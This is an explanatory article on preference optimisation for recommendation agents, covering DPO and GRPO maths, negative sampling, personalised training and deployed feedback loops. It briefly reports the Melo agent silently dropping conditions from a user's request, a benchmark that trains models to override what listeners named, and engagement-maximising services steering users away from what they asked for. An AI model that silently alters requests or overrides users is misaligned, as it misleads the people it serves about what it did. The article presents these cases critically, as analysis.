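# Preference Optimisation for Recommendation Agents: Interpreting Requests, Using Tools and Learning from Feedback

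## What is a recommendation agent, and what would it mean to align one with a user?

A recommender system is software that selects a few items, such as songs, films, news stories or shoes, for one person from a catalogue too large to browse. Most large music, video and shopping services use one. For most of their history, these systems have used records of what people clicked, played or bought to predict what each person would choose next, then shown the items with the highest estimates.

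A recommendation agent is a newer kind of recommender that takes requests in ordinary words. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, decides at each step whether to ask a question, search the catalogue, filter or rank the results, or explain a recommendation. The people who build these agents want them "aligned" with the user's preferences. Much of the difficulty in the subject comes from the several meanings of that phrase, which can lead an agent to recommend different songs for the same dinner.

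### From scoring items to choosing actions

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes how an ordinary recommender works. Moderation first removes whatever breaks the service's rules. A fast, crude search then narrows the catalogue, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model scores each candidate, largely by the predicted probability that the user will react in some desired way, such as sharing it or spending time on it. Many services then reorder the top of the list so that it isn't all one topic or source. Spotify (2021) described giving its models playlists, listening histories and context such as the time of day, drawn from nearly half a trillion events every day.

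Nearly all of those events are implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that a service treats as a sign of preference, such as a purchase, a full listen or a skip. Explicit feedback is what a user deliberately says about a recommendation, such as a rating or a correction. Implicit feedback is plentiful but hard to interpret. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that people reply to posts that anger them and watch videos out of temptation, so a click is weaker evidence of value than a deliberate "like". Stray and colleagues also note that if older people read more slowly, a service that measures reading time will overestimate how much they enjoyed an article. Explicit feedback is clearer but scarce, since surveys reach only a tiny fraction of users.

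Suppose a listener types "something calm for dinner with my parents". An ordinary recommender might match "calm" to a tag and "dinner" to the time of day, but its data probably has nothing that corresponds to "with my parents". A language model can at least work with the whole request. The survey *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that repeatedly observes, reasons, optionally plans, acts, and updates its records.

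In the dinner example, the loop might start with what the agent can observe: the request, the time (half past six on a Sunday), and a stored profile showing that this listener mostly plays loud indie rock and sometimes, late at night, one mellow singer-songwriter. The model then works out what the request implies. "Calm" limits tempo and volume. "Dinner" suggests an hour or two of music that people can talk over. "With my parents" adds two people the profile doesn't cover, and probably rules out swearing. The agent then plans its next step. It could ask what the parents like, which would take the listener some effort, or go straight to searching. If it searches, it calls a catalogue search for quiet acoustic tracks, a filter that removes explicit lyrics, and a ranking model that orders the rest. If only four tracks come back, it loosens a condition and searches again. It then recommends a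 playlist with a sentence of explanation.

The listener skips two piano pieces and types "less piano, Mum loves bossa nova". The agent should record that the listener's mother loves bossa nova. It could easily record this as the listener's own taste, which would distort next week's recommendations.

*Melo* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a working agent of roughly this kind on NetEase Cloud Music, a Chinese streaming service. It has five stages: understand, plan, execute, reflect and synthesize. When a user asked for "niche Icelandic post-punk", the first search found three tracks. At the reflect stage, the model judged both the country and the genre too narrow, so the second round searched for Nordic post-punk, Nordic alternative rock and anything matching "cold Icelandic atmosphere". That search found 42 candidates, and the user got a playlist of 15, although the request had been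 for Icelandic music. In early tests, the designers found that the agent dropped conditions without telling anyone. They concluded that a retry should be measured both by how many candidates it recovers and by how much of the original request it preserves.

Lin and colleagues write an agent as a set of five parts:

A = (L_θ, π, P, M, T)

L_θ is the language model, where θ denotes its adjustable numerical weights. π is the controller, the surrounding program that prompts the model, passes on its tool calls and decides the order of the steps. P is the profile of lasting tastes, M the memory of earlier exchanges, and T the set of tools. The survey calls π the "policy", but work on training usually uses that word for the language model, whose choices the training adjusts.

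At each turn *t*, the user supplies an input u_t, and the system picks an action a_t based on its internal state s_t and the history so far, h_t = (u_1, y_1, …, u_t), where each y is an earlier output. An ordinary recommender is the special case in which the only permitted action is to show a list.

The five parts also show where a correction can be made. Training methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) change θ. Writing down "Mum loves bossa nova" changes M but not the model. Melo's designers steer their agent with prompts and fixed rules, and have not trained its controller.

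### How much the agent decides

Lin and colleagues sort recommenders by level of autonomy, from L0 to L6. L6, a self-governing society of agents, is hypothetical. The last column of the table below applies the other levels to the dinner request.

| Level | What the system can do | With the dinner request |
|---|---|---|
| L0, passive | Ranks items from past behaviour | Never uses the sentence |
| L1, conversational | Replies in a chat from the model's own knowledge | Names calm songs, some perhaps missing from the catalogue |
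| L2, retrieval-grounded | Looks up histories or item facts to support a conventional ranker | Finds the listener's quieter favourites first |
| L3, tool-using | Chooses among search, filter and ranking tools | Adds the filter for explicit lyrics |
| L4, single planner | Splits the task into steps, checks results and corrects them | Finds four tracks, loosens a condition, searches again |
| L5, several agents | Divides the work among specialised agents | One agent picks songs and another checks them against the occasion |

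Research has moved quickly up this scale. The survey counts roughly 30 papers from 2024 and 90 from 2025, and single planners (L4) make up over 40% of the literature. It doesn't always classify borderline systems consistently. RecMind, an early language-model recommender, is listed in one place as an assistant to a conventional system and in another as an agent that replaces one.

A higher-level agent is not necessarily a better recommender. Wang and colleagues first let the model choose every next step in a loop, but small errors compounded and too few requests succeeded, so they fixed the order of the stages. In *The Future is Agentic*, Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo (2025) distinguish between being agentic in structure and being agentic in control. A system with separate subtasks, tools and a memory can be agentic in structure even if its designers set the sequence in advance, but it is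 agentic in control only if it chooses its own next action. Melo falls between the two because its stages run in a fixed order, but at the reflect stage the model chooses whether to go on, rewrite its reading of the request, relax a condition, or give up and return a partial result.

The same two researchers divide the work of an agent into three layers. The recommendation layer matches items to the user and ranks them. The interaction layer handles conversation, such as deciding whether to ask about the parents and how to explain the playlist. The orchestration layer chooses tools, manages memory and checks intermediate results. This division guards against the common mistake of judging an agent by its conversation or tool use alone, since an agent can ask a well-phrased question, call every tool correctly and still play the wrong music.

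Their own pilot experiment gives some reason for caution. It compared a single call to a language model with several multi-agent pipelines, all predicting the next item in Amazon shopping histories. On representative samples, the single call was Pareto-efficient, meaning that no alternative beat it in one respect without being worse in another. Splitting the task or combining several rankings helped mainly for people with very varied histories. The experiment varied the system's structure but not its autonomy, and it included no typed requests, so it bears more on ranking than on whether an agent can interpret "with my parents".

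### Four meanings of "aligned with the user"

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system might align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (what behaviour suggests a person wants), informed preferences (what they would want if rational and well informed), interests, and values. AI researchers often confuse them, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). For a recommendation agent, four broader categories are usually enough: fitting the user's past behaviour, following the present request, satisfying the user in the moment, and serving the user by their own later judgement.

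Ordinary recommenders already fit past behaviour, which at dinner would mean playing loud indie rock. There is a decent case for this approach, because the data are plentiful and people's habits show tastes they would never think to put into words. Gabriel objects that many different sets of motives would explain the same behaviour, and that behaviour covers only the situations a person has been in. This listener may never have played music for their parents from this account. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that preferences can be adaptive, meaning that people may come to want what they are used to getting.

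Following the present request involves the listener's intent, which is what they want from this request as distinct from their lasting tastes. It covers Gabriel's first two targets, instructions and intentions, which differ. If a listener asks for "something calm", two hours of recorded rainfall would satisfy the instruction but miss the intention, which was presumably a pleasant evening.

Past choices and present requests can conflict even when the request is unambiguous. Suresh (2026), in *When the Label Ignores the Request*, audited a music benchmark, a standard test set, in which one language model plays the listener and another the recommender. Whichever track the recommender model played next counts as the correct answer. Suresh's detector found the listener asking for a song by name in 82 of 8,000 turns, and in 41 of those 82 the "correct" track was a different song. In one case, the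 listener requests Parliament's "Mothership Connection (Star Child)", but the official answer is "Intimate Connection" by Kleeer. The likely cause is that the recommender model had to choose from a pool of 16 to 32 tracks without repeating any, so it often could not comply. The conflicts are concentrated late in conversations, when fewer tracks remain. Because the dialogues are synthetic, these results don't measure how often real services ignore real people's requests, but a model trained to reproduce the benchmark's answers is repeatedly trained to override what the user asked for.

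Satisfying the user in the moment might mean playing the mellow singer-songwriter, because the listener recognises the song and taps the thumbs-up. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) describes a similar case, in which someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. Suppose, for illustration, that the singer keeps this person listening for twelve tracks on average once started, that calm music keeps them for four, and that they always accept calm music. A service that maximises listening time will then do better by offering the singer unless the listener accepts the singer less than a third of the time. To be offered calm music, the listener must therefore turn down the singer, whom they enjoy, more than two-thirds of the time. Shirali shows that even a signal that takes a little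 effort, such as an extra click, can lighten this burden considerably. A typed request is a much richer signal, provided the service acts on it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why the problem can't be seen from the listening record alone. They compare a platform to a party host who refills a guest's empty bowl of crisps when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In their model, after each item a person has some probability *q* of still wanting more. If only *q* mattered, longer sessions would mean happier people, but each item also has a probability *p* of drawing the person on to the next before they have thought about it. Sessions lengthen when *q* rises, because people go on getting something out of them, but also when *p* rises, because people stay after they have stopped getting anything out of them.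 Session length alone therefore doesn't show the operator which probability has risen, even if the operator wants only the users' happiness.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective, long-run self as the one whose preferences count, which leads to the last of the four meanings. Suppose that on Monday morning the listener remembers that the singer's best-loved album is about a divorce, and that their father went quiet during the meal. They wish they had played the bossa nova records their mother used to put on when they were small. The listener now judges Sunday's recommendation differently, and the thumbs-up they gave it was a mistake. People sometimes notice such a gap only when asked. In interviews with young adults for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), one participant realised that their feed "isn't always something I care about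 or agree with".

Later judgement looks like the best of the four targets. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) supports something near it, arguing that preferences are useful evidence of people's values but should not be the target themselves. Later judgement is also the hardest target to use. Hardly any service asks users on Monday what they thought, so the agent has to guess what they will later endorse, and it can use that guess to justify overruling what they just asked for. Stray and colleagues raise a harder case than the dinner, asking whether software that can infer a user has an eating disorder should refuse them the dieting videos they want. Later judgement can also be unfair to the recommendation, since a listener who quarrelled with their parents over money may remember the music badly whatever was played.

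All four meanings concern one user, but the parents also have to listen to the playlist. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) includes the goals of designers and of society as a whole in its definition of the alignment problem for recommenders. For a single request, though, conflicts within one person are enough to change the playlist.

### Scoring a ranked list

Researchers usually grade a list of recommendations with NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. It runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right items are nearer the top. An item at rank *i* contributes its relevance (here 1 for a right item and 0 for a wrong one) divided by log₂(*i* + 1). NDCG is the sum of these contributions divided by the sum for the best possible ordering. If there is only one right item, the list scores 1/log₂ 2 = 1 with that item at rank 1, about 0.63 at rank 2, and 1/log₂ 4 = 0.5 at rank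 3. NDCG@20, a common variant, counts only the top 20 items.

The formula can be applied only once someone has decided which item is "right". Suppose a ranker trained on the listener's history answers the dinner request with the indie-rock favourite first, the mellow singer second and a quiet guitar piece third, and leaves out the bossa nova. That list gets a different grade depending on which of the four is treated as the right item.

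| Meaning of "aligned" | Right track | Rank | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits past behaviour | Indie-rock favourite | 1 | 1 |
| Satisfies in the moment | Mellow singer | 2 | 0.63 |
| Follows the request | Quiet guitar piece | 3 | 0.5 |
| Serves by later judgement | Mother's bossa nova | absent | 0 |

Suresh tested this change in grading by adding the song the listener had named as a second right answer on about 1.5% of the training turns. He then compared the retrained ranker with a control that could detect the same requests but learned only from the official answers. On the 43 test turns where the request and the official answer diverged, NDCG@20 rose from 0.523 for the control to 0.802 for the retrained ranker, counting either answer as correct. The control's 0.523 is weaker than it looks, because under the standard formula, with two acceptable tracks, a list that puts the official one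 first and omits the requested one still scores 1/1.63, or about 0.61. The plain counts are easier to interpret. In the 41 outright conflicts, the control left the requested song out of its top 20 eighteen times, and the retrained ranker did so once. Over all 8,000 turns, the official score went from 0.1908 to 0.1914.

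## How does preference optimisation turn feedback into changed behaviour?

Suresh changed a ranker's recommendations by changing which songs counted as right. Often, though, feedback doesn't identify a right answer. The listener who typed "less piano, Mum loves bossa nova" showed a preference for one kind of playlist over another without naming a correct one. Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons like this. It defines a loss, a number that is high when the model doesn't match the recorded choices, then adjusts the model's weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

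### From choices to scores

A preference pair consists of a request *x*, a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l (*w* for "win", *l* for "lose"). Learning from pairs takes some assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every output a hidden score, r(x, y), and supposes that people usually, but not always, pick the output with the higher score. If two outputs have scores r_1 and r_2, then

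P(first preferred to second) = e^r_1 / (e^r_1 + e^r_2) = σ(r_1 − r_2)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If a bossa nova playlist scores 2 and a piano playlist scores 1, the listener picks the bossa nova with probability σ(1), about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

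Nobody can observe these scores, so engineers train a reward model to estimate them. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Its loss on each pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). The loss is 0.31 if the model gives the listener's actual choice a 73% probability, and 1.31 if it gives that choice 27%.

The next step is to train the policy (the language model) to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly:

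maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

π_θ is the policy in training. π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two are: it is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the policy's own outputs, and it is zero only when they are identical. β sets the price of moving away.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. For example, a music service might recommend the same twelve songs for every dinner request.

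This two-stage procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The standard algorithm for the second stage, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), must generate new outputs throughout training and run several large models at once. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### Deriving the DPO loss

For one request, writing out the KL term turns the objective into the average, over outputs *y* from the policy π, of

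r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Dividing by β and reversing the sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log { π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)] }

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution over outputs, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), fixes that and gives a proper policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

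The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. So the best policy is π*, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

That formula is no use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible output. The trick is to run it backwards and solve for the reward:

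r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. Both outputs answer the same request, so both contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels. What remains is the probability of a recorded choice in terms of policies alone. Replacing the unknown π* with the trainable π_θ, and asking for the θ that makes the recorded choices most probable, gives the DPO loss:

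L_DPO = −E log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The penalty for distance is still there. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, it is now implicit in the reference-model terms.

In the original experiments, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of forum posts above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's summaries at its best setting. The models had at most 6 billion parameters and none of the tasks involved recommendation, so the results are stronger evidence for the algebra behind DPO than for any particular use of it in a music service.

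### One update on two playlists

Suppose the agent offers the dinner listener playlist A, bossa nova with some quiet guitar, and playlist B, mostly piano. The listener picks A. Before training, the policy and the reference are the same model, so the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) is zero for both playlists. An update then raises A's log-ratio to +0.5 and lowers B's to −0.5, and β is set to the common default of 0.1.

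| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of A | 0 | +0.5 |
| Log-ratio of B | 0 | −0.5 |
| Margin, 0.1 × (A − B) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Implied chance of preferring A | 50% | 52.5% |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.644 |

Playlist A is now e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely as under the reference model, and B is 0.61 times as likely. The gradient, the direction in which the weights should move, explains how the update did this:

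∇L_DPO = −β · E{ σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) · [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)] }

r̂ is the implicit reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref). Following the gradient downhill makes A more likely and B less likely. The factor σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) sets the strength of the push. It is 0.5 at the start and 0.475 after the update, but would be 0.88 if the model had B ahead by a margin of 2. Mistakes therefore get larger corrections than pairs the model already orders correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

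The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 and −2 would also give a margin of 0.1 and a loss of 0.644, even though A would be only 37% as likely as before. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that the agent will play more bossa nova.

The update also changed weights that all users share, so the next person who asks for dinner music will probably get a little more bossa nova too.

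### When there is a score instead of a pair

DPO uses comparisons that somebody has already recorded. GRPO has the model make fresh attempts and scores them. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for mathematics problems. PPO trains a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict how well an attempt should do. GRPO saves that cost by comparing each attempt with the average of its group. For each request *q*, a frozen copy of the current policy, π_old, produces *G* attempts, o_1 to o_G. A reward model or a fixed rule scores them r_1 to r_G, and each attempt receives an advantage:

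Â_i = [r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)] / std(r_1, …, r_G)

An attempt that beats its group's average has a positive advantage. In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Training then maximises

J_GRPO = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t { min( ρ_i,t Â_i , clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_i ) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) } ]

|o_i| is the number of tokens in attempt *i*, and ρ_i,t is the probability of its token *t* under the policy in training divided by its probability under π_old. Making the tokens of good attempts likelier raises the objective, as does making the tokens of bad attempts less likely. The clip removes any further gain once a token's probability has moved by more than a fraction ε in the rewarded direction, which keeps one lucky attempt from changing the model too much. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question and a β of 0.04.

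Some later work drops the KL penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025). *Reasoning Curriculum* also discards groups in which every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong, since they don't show which attempts are better. Dropping the penalty makes sense when a rule checks the answer, because the rule stays accurate however far the model drifts. A learned estimate of somebody's taste in music can become less accurate as the model drifts, so a recommendation agent probably needs the penalty more than a mathematics model does.

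GRPO suits ranking feedback, where a program can score any list the model produces. If a service knows which song the listener later played, it can compute NDCG for 64 new playlists and give partial credit to one that puts the song second. Feedback such as "less piano" lets the service say which of two playlists is better but gives it no formula for scoring a third, so it is more naturally used to form a DPO pair.

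Developers can convert scores into pairs, but this loses information. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for LLM-Enhanced Recommendation Systems*, had a language model write ten descriptions of each user's tastes and fed them to a conventional ranker. They scored each description by the NDCG of the resulting list, then used the best and worst as a pair for DPO. This discarded the other eight descriptions and the size of the difference between the best and worst scores. On a dataset of a million film ratings, NDCG@5 for one ranker rose from 0.771 without any descriptions to 0.779 with the full method. Removing the descriptions reduced performance more than removing the DPO step, so most of the benefit seems to have come from simply giving the ranker text about the user.

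### An unplayed song is not a rejected song

In the standard DPO recipe, a person sees both outputs and picks one. A recommender's logs rarely contain such direct comparisons. They record that the listener played an indie-rock track, and the developer then has to choose a "rejected" item, usually a song the listener didn't play. But the listener may never have seen that song. *Generative Pseudo-Labeling for Pre-Ranking with LLMs* (2026) points out that a service gets feedback only on the items it shows, and that it tends to show popular ones. If it never offered this listener any bossa nova, the logs can't contain the listener's reaction to it.

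The DPO gradient can make these false rejections worse because it gives more weight to pairs where the model's ranking contradicts the label. Suppose earlier training has correctly moved the model towards bossa nova, so that the bossa nova track's implicit reward is 1 higher than the indie track's. A pair that marks the bossa nova track as rejected now gets a weight of σ(1) = 0.73, up from the initial 0.5. Training on that pair makes the track even less likely to appear, so the listener is even less likely to play it.

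Picking rejected songs at random from the whole catalogue would avoid most false rejections, but the pairs would teach the model little because it doesn't need much training to rank indie rock above nursery rhymes for this listener. Songs that the model already ranks highly are more informative, but *Dual-Tree LLM-Enhanced Negative Sampling for Implicit Collaborative Filtering* (2026) warns that some of these "hard negatives" reflect real preferences the user hasn't had a chance to act on. It uses a language model to look for likely false rejections in advance, which worked substantially better than rules or conventional classifiers in a test with simulated cases.

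*Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* (2026) proposes a compromise, drawing the rejected item at random from the model's top *K* candidates. With *K* at 50, a bossa nova track near the top would be drawn as the rejected item about once in fifty times instead of every time. *Correct and Weight* (2026) instead reduces the penalty on items that the model is unsure about. *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) argues for using many more rejected items per chosen one, because they give the model more to distinguish. This is reasonable if nearly all of them are unwanted, but it also adds more false rejections.

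None of these methods shows what the listener would have said about an unseen song. *Evidence Before Sampling* (2026), which presents another way to select negatives, warns against interpreting the method's output as a customer's dislike of a product.

### Two listeners, one reward

Even error-free preference pairs cause problems when they come from people with different tastes. Suppose Ana and Ben both ask for calm dinner music. Ana always prefers the bossa nova playlist to the piano one, and Ben always prefers the piano. A developer pools 100 choices from each and trains a model on them with the request as its only context.

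The bossa nova playlist wins half of the 200 comparisons, so the best Bradley-Terry fit gives both playlists the same score. The DPO loss is lowest at a margin of zero, where training began, so the model doesn't learn which playlist to offer either person, even though each answered with perfect consistency.

An uneven split is worse for the minority. If 70% of the choices come from people like Ana, the fitted reward favours bossa nova by only log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(0.85/β), which is a factor of about 4,800 when β is 0.1. A model that used to offer the two playlists equally often would, at the optimum, offer bossa nova 99.98% of the time. Real training normally stops well short of the optimum, and a β of 1 would reproduce the 70-30 split. Still, it is a little misleading to say that pooling "averages" people's preferences,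 because the policy can end up serving the majority almost exclusively even though the reward is an average.

The remedy is to include the user, *u*, in what the model conditions on:

P(y_1 preferred to y_2 | x, u) = σ(r(x, u, y_1) − r(x, u, y_2))

Ana's and Ben's answers no longer contradict each other. The model can learn a positive margin for bossa nova when the prompt describes Ana and a negative one when it describes Ben, which lowers the loss on both sets of pairs. The DPO algebra is unchanged because *u* becomes part of the request. The remaining practical problem is how to describe a user who does not appear in the training data.

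### Inferring a personal reward from a few examples

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), short for few-shot preference optimization, describes new users by their earlier choices. Each training example puts several of one user's labelled pairs into the prompt and computes the loss on a different pair from the same user. Over many users, the model learns to infer tastes from examples, and it can do this for a new user without any change to its weights. Eight two-way choices can distinguish at most 2^8, or 256, kinds of user.

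The main version uses IPO, a relative of DPO. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, whereas IPO penalises the squared distance between that gap and a fixed target of 1/(2β).

Singh and colleagues couldn't find a large, suitable set of real people's preferences, so they generated more than a million synthetic ones. One task, writing reviews, includes users with opposite tastes, like Ana and Ben. The largest test, Roleplay, used 1,500 invented people and everyday questions such as what to do at the weekend. GPT-4o read each person's description and judged which of two answers would suit them better. The percentages below are win rates against the original 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

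| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled IPO, no information about the user | 72.4% |
| FSPO, 1 example | 65.7% |
| FSPO, 4 examples | 72.1% |
| FSPO, 8 examples | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
| Original model, given the true description | 90.9% |

Conditioning on the user adds about ten points to pooled training with eight examples but nothing with four or fewer, so a service may not be able to personalise this way from a new user's first couple of corrections. Writing a description first also improves the model, bringing it almost level with one that had the true description.

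The synthetic users were unusually easy to learn from. When a description didn't settle a choice, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a matching detail to the description so that later choices would agree with it. This cut the uncertainty in the labels from 0.64 to 0.13 nats (a coin toss has 0.69). Real people are less consistent, so eight of their choices presumably reveal less.

The results with real people are still encouraging. Fifty participants labelled some pairs and then compared answers to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained only to imitate varied answers 72% of the time. Neither comparison was with a pooled preference model, so the study can't isolate the benefit of conditioning on the user. In a separate test on PRISM, a set of real people's preferences, FSPO predicted which answer a new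 user preferred 82.8% of the time, against 61.7% for pooled IPO. This is probably the best evidence here that pooling loses useful information about individual users, although the task was to choose between chatbot answers, many of them on contested values, rather than catalogue items.

### When a choice doesn't fit the history

FSPO treats each labelled choice as a true preference. In *More Than What Was Chosen*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2026) suspect that many recorded choices are noise. Their example is someone who watches romances and fantasies but once watches an action film, perhaps because somebody else was using the account. They had a language model rate how well each purchase in a set of Amazon histories followed from the earlier ones, on a scale from 1 to 7, and about 30% scored below 4.

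Their method, Conflict-Aware DPO, combines what the user chose with what would have been consistent with the user's history. For each user, they take the chosen item and two random items that the user didn't buy. A language model writes a reason for recommending each one and gives it a coherence score. The unbought item with the higher score becomes the "hard" rejected item and the other the "easy" one. Training aims for the order chosen, hard, easy, using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings:

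P(c ≻ h ≻ e) = [e^g_c / (e^g_c + e^g_h + e^g_e)] · [e^g_h / (e^g_h + e^g_e)]

Each *g* is DPO's implicit reward for the chosen (*c*), hard (*h*) or easy (*e*) item. The first factor is the chance that the chosen item ranks first among the three, and the second is the chance that the hard item ranks above the easy one.

In 32% to 40% of cases, depending on the product category, the hard item had a higher coherence score than the one the user bought. To handle these conflicts, the method multiplies each difference in reward by a weight between 0 and 1:

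w_i,j = Φ( (μ_i − μ_j) / √(s_i² + s_j²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is an item's coherence score after adjustment by a small text model, and *s* is the estimated uncertainty in it. The weight is thus the estimated probability that item *i* really is more coherent than item *j*. The loss becomes

L = −E[ log σ( −log( e^(w_c,h (g_h − g_c)) + e^(w_c,e (g_e − g_c)) ) ) + log σ( w_h,e (g_h − g_e) ) ]

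Park and colleagues' gradient always raises the chosen item's probability relative to the rejected ones, but less strongly when the weight is small. They describe this as suppressing a chosen item that conflicts with the history, which overstates the effect. The weights also vary little. In the averages they plot, the weight between the chosen and hard items runs from about 0.47 in conflicts to 0.53 in agreements, and the weight between the chosen and easy items reaches about 0.60. A constant weight of 0.5 would have exactly the same effect as halving β, so much of the weighting's effect could be a change in β. A comparison with an ordinary ranking loss at half the β would test this.

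In the offline tests, a 4-billion-parameter model had to pick the item a shopper bought from a list that also held 29 unseen items. Conflict-Aware DPO put the right item first more often than any of the roughly 19 rival methods in all five Amazon categories, with hit rates from 4.8% for health products to 12.2% for scientific supplies. The next best figures in those two categories were 4.6% and 7.6%. The scores to beat were low, since a random guess from 30 items is right 3.3% of the time, and SASRec, a standard non-language recommender, scored between 2.7% and 4.2%. The test also counts the recorded purchase as the right answer, although the method is based on the premise that nearly a third of those purchases don't reflect what people really want.

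Training was 3.14 times as fast as for Rec-R1, a recommender that uses GRPO, and slightly slower than plain DPO.

The live test is more informative. SK Telecom, a South Korean telecoms company, piloted a customised version in August and November 2025, showing each customer one recommendation.

| Version | Times shown | Click rate | Purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random item | 180,080 | 9.90% | 1.58% |
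| Conventional machine-learning model | 127,830 | 9.34% | 2.01% |
| Language model, imitation training only | 6,500 | 13.56% | 1.81% |
| Conflict-Aware DPO | 79,500 | 15.03% | 2.60% |

The preference-trained model's click rate was about 1.61 times that of the conventional model (the paper's abstract gives 1.65), but the conventional model got fewer clicks than random items did. The imitation-trained language model is a better comparison because it also displayed a reason with each recommendation. Its click rate was 4.2 percentage points above the conventional model's, compared with 5.7 for the preference-trained model. That leaves about 1.5 points for preference training, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 2.4. The imitation-trained model ran for only about two weeks, so some of that difference might come from timing. No group received plain DPO, so we can't tell from the pilot how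 much the conflict weighting contributed. A persuasive explanation can also attract clicks as readily as a good recommendation can.

Seven specialists broadly agreed with the language model's coherence scores, with a rank correlation of 0.71 over roughly 400 examples. But they were judging whether a purchase fitted the shopper's history, and nobody asked the shoppers whether they were glad they had made it. The dinner listener was happy with bossa nova, but it doesn't fit a history of loud indie rock, so this method would treat the choice as probable noise and learn less from it. That is sensible when recommending music for the listener's commute, but not for the next dinner with their parents.

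## How do deployed services turn what users do into training data?

The methods described so far learn from a fixed collection of records. A running service gathers new records every day, many of them reactions to its own recommendations, and can use them to train the agent's next version. Spotify and Douyin Music, ByteDance's streaming app in China, have both trained agents on their listeners' behaviour and tested the agents live.

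### Spotify's preference-tuning cycle

Spotify's AI Playlist turns a typed idea into a playlist. Spotify first offered it in beta to paying subscribers in the UK and Australia, then in the US, Canada, Ireland and New Zealand. The company's research post *Personalizing Agentic AI to Users' Musical Tastes with Scalable Preference Optimization*, which the developer-news site daily.dev summarises, combines reward models with DPO in a "flywheel" that keeps adapting a music agent to people's listening. With those parts, one turn of the cycle might handle the dinner request like this:

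1. The agent generates several playlists for the request, say four.
2. A reward model, which engineers have fitted to past listening, estimates the chance that the listener would play each one to the end: 70%, 62%, 55% and 40%.
3. The best and worst become a preference pair.
4. DPO trains the agent on many such pairs.
5. The service deploys the new version, and listeners' plays and skips go into fitting the next reward model.

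The last step normally includes a test. *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation* (Zhao and Schultzberg) describes teams running experiments to compare new versions of a model.

DPO increased listening time by 4%, according to daily.dev's summary of another Spotify post, written for the NeurIPS 2025 conference. The summary lists preference training under AI Playlist, so the figure presumably covers only listening through that feature. It doesn't give the comparison group, the length of the test or the number of listeners.

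A 4% rise would be remarkable across the whole service, but it is easier to believe within a single new feature. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) reports a two-week test on millions of listeners, in which a new version of Spotify's playlist ranker raised minutes played by 0.50%. That gain was of the same order as the one from an earlier rebuild of the ranker from the ground up.

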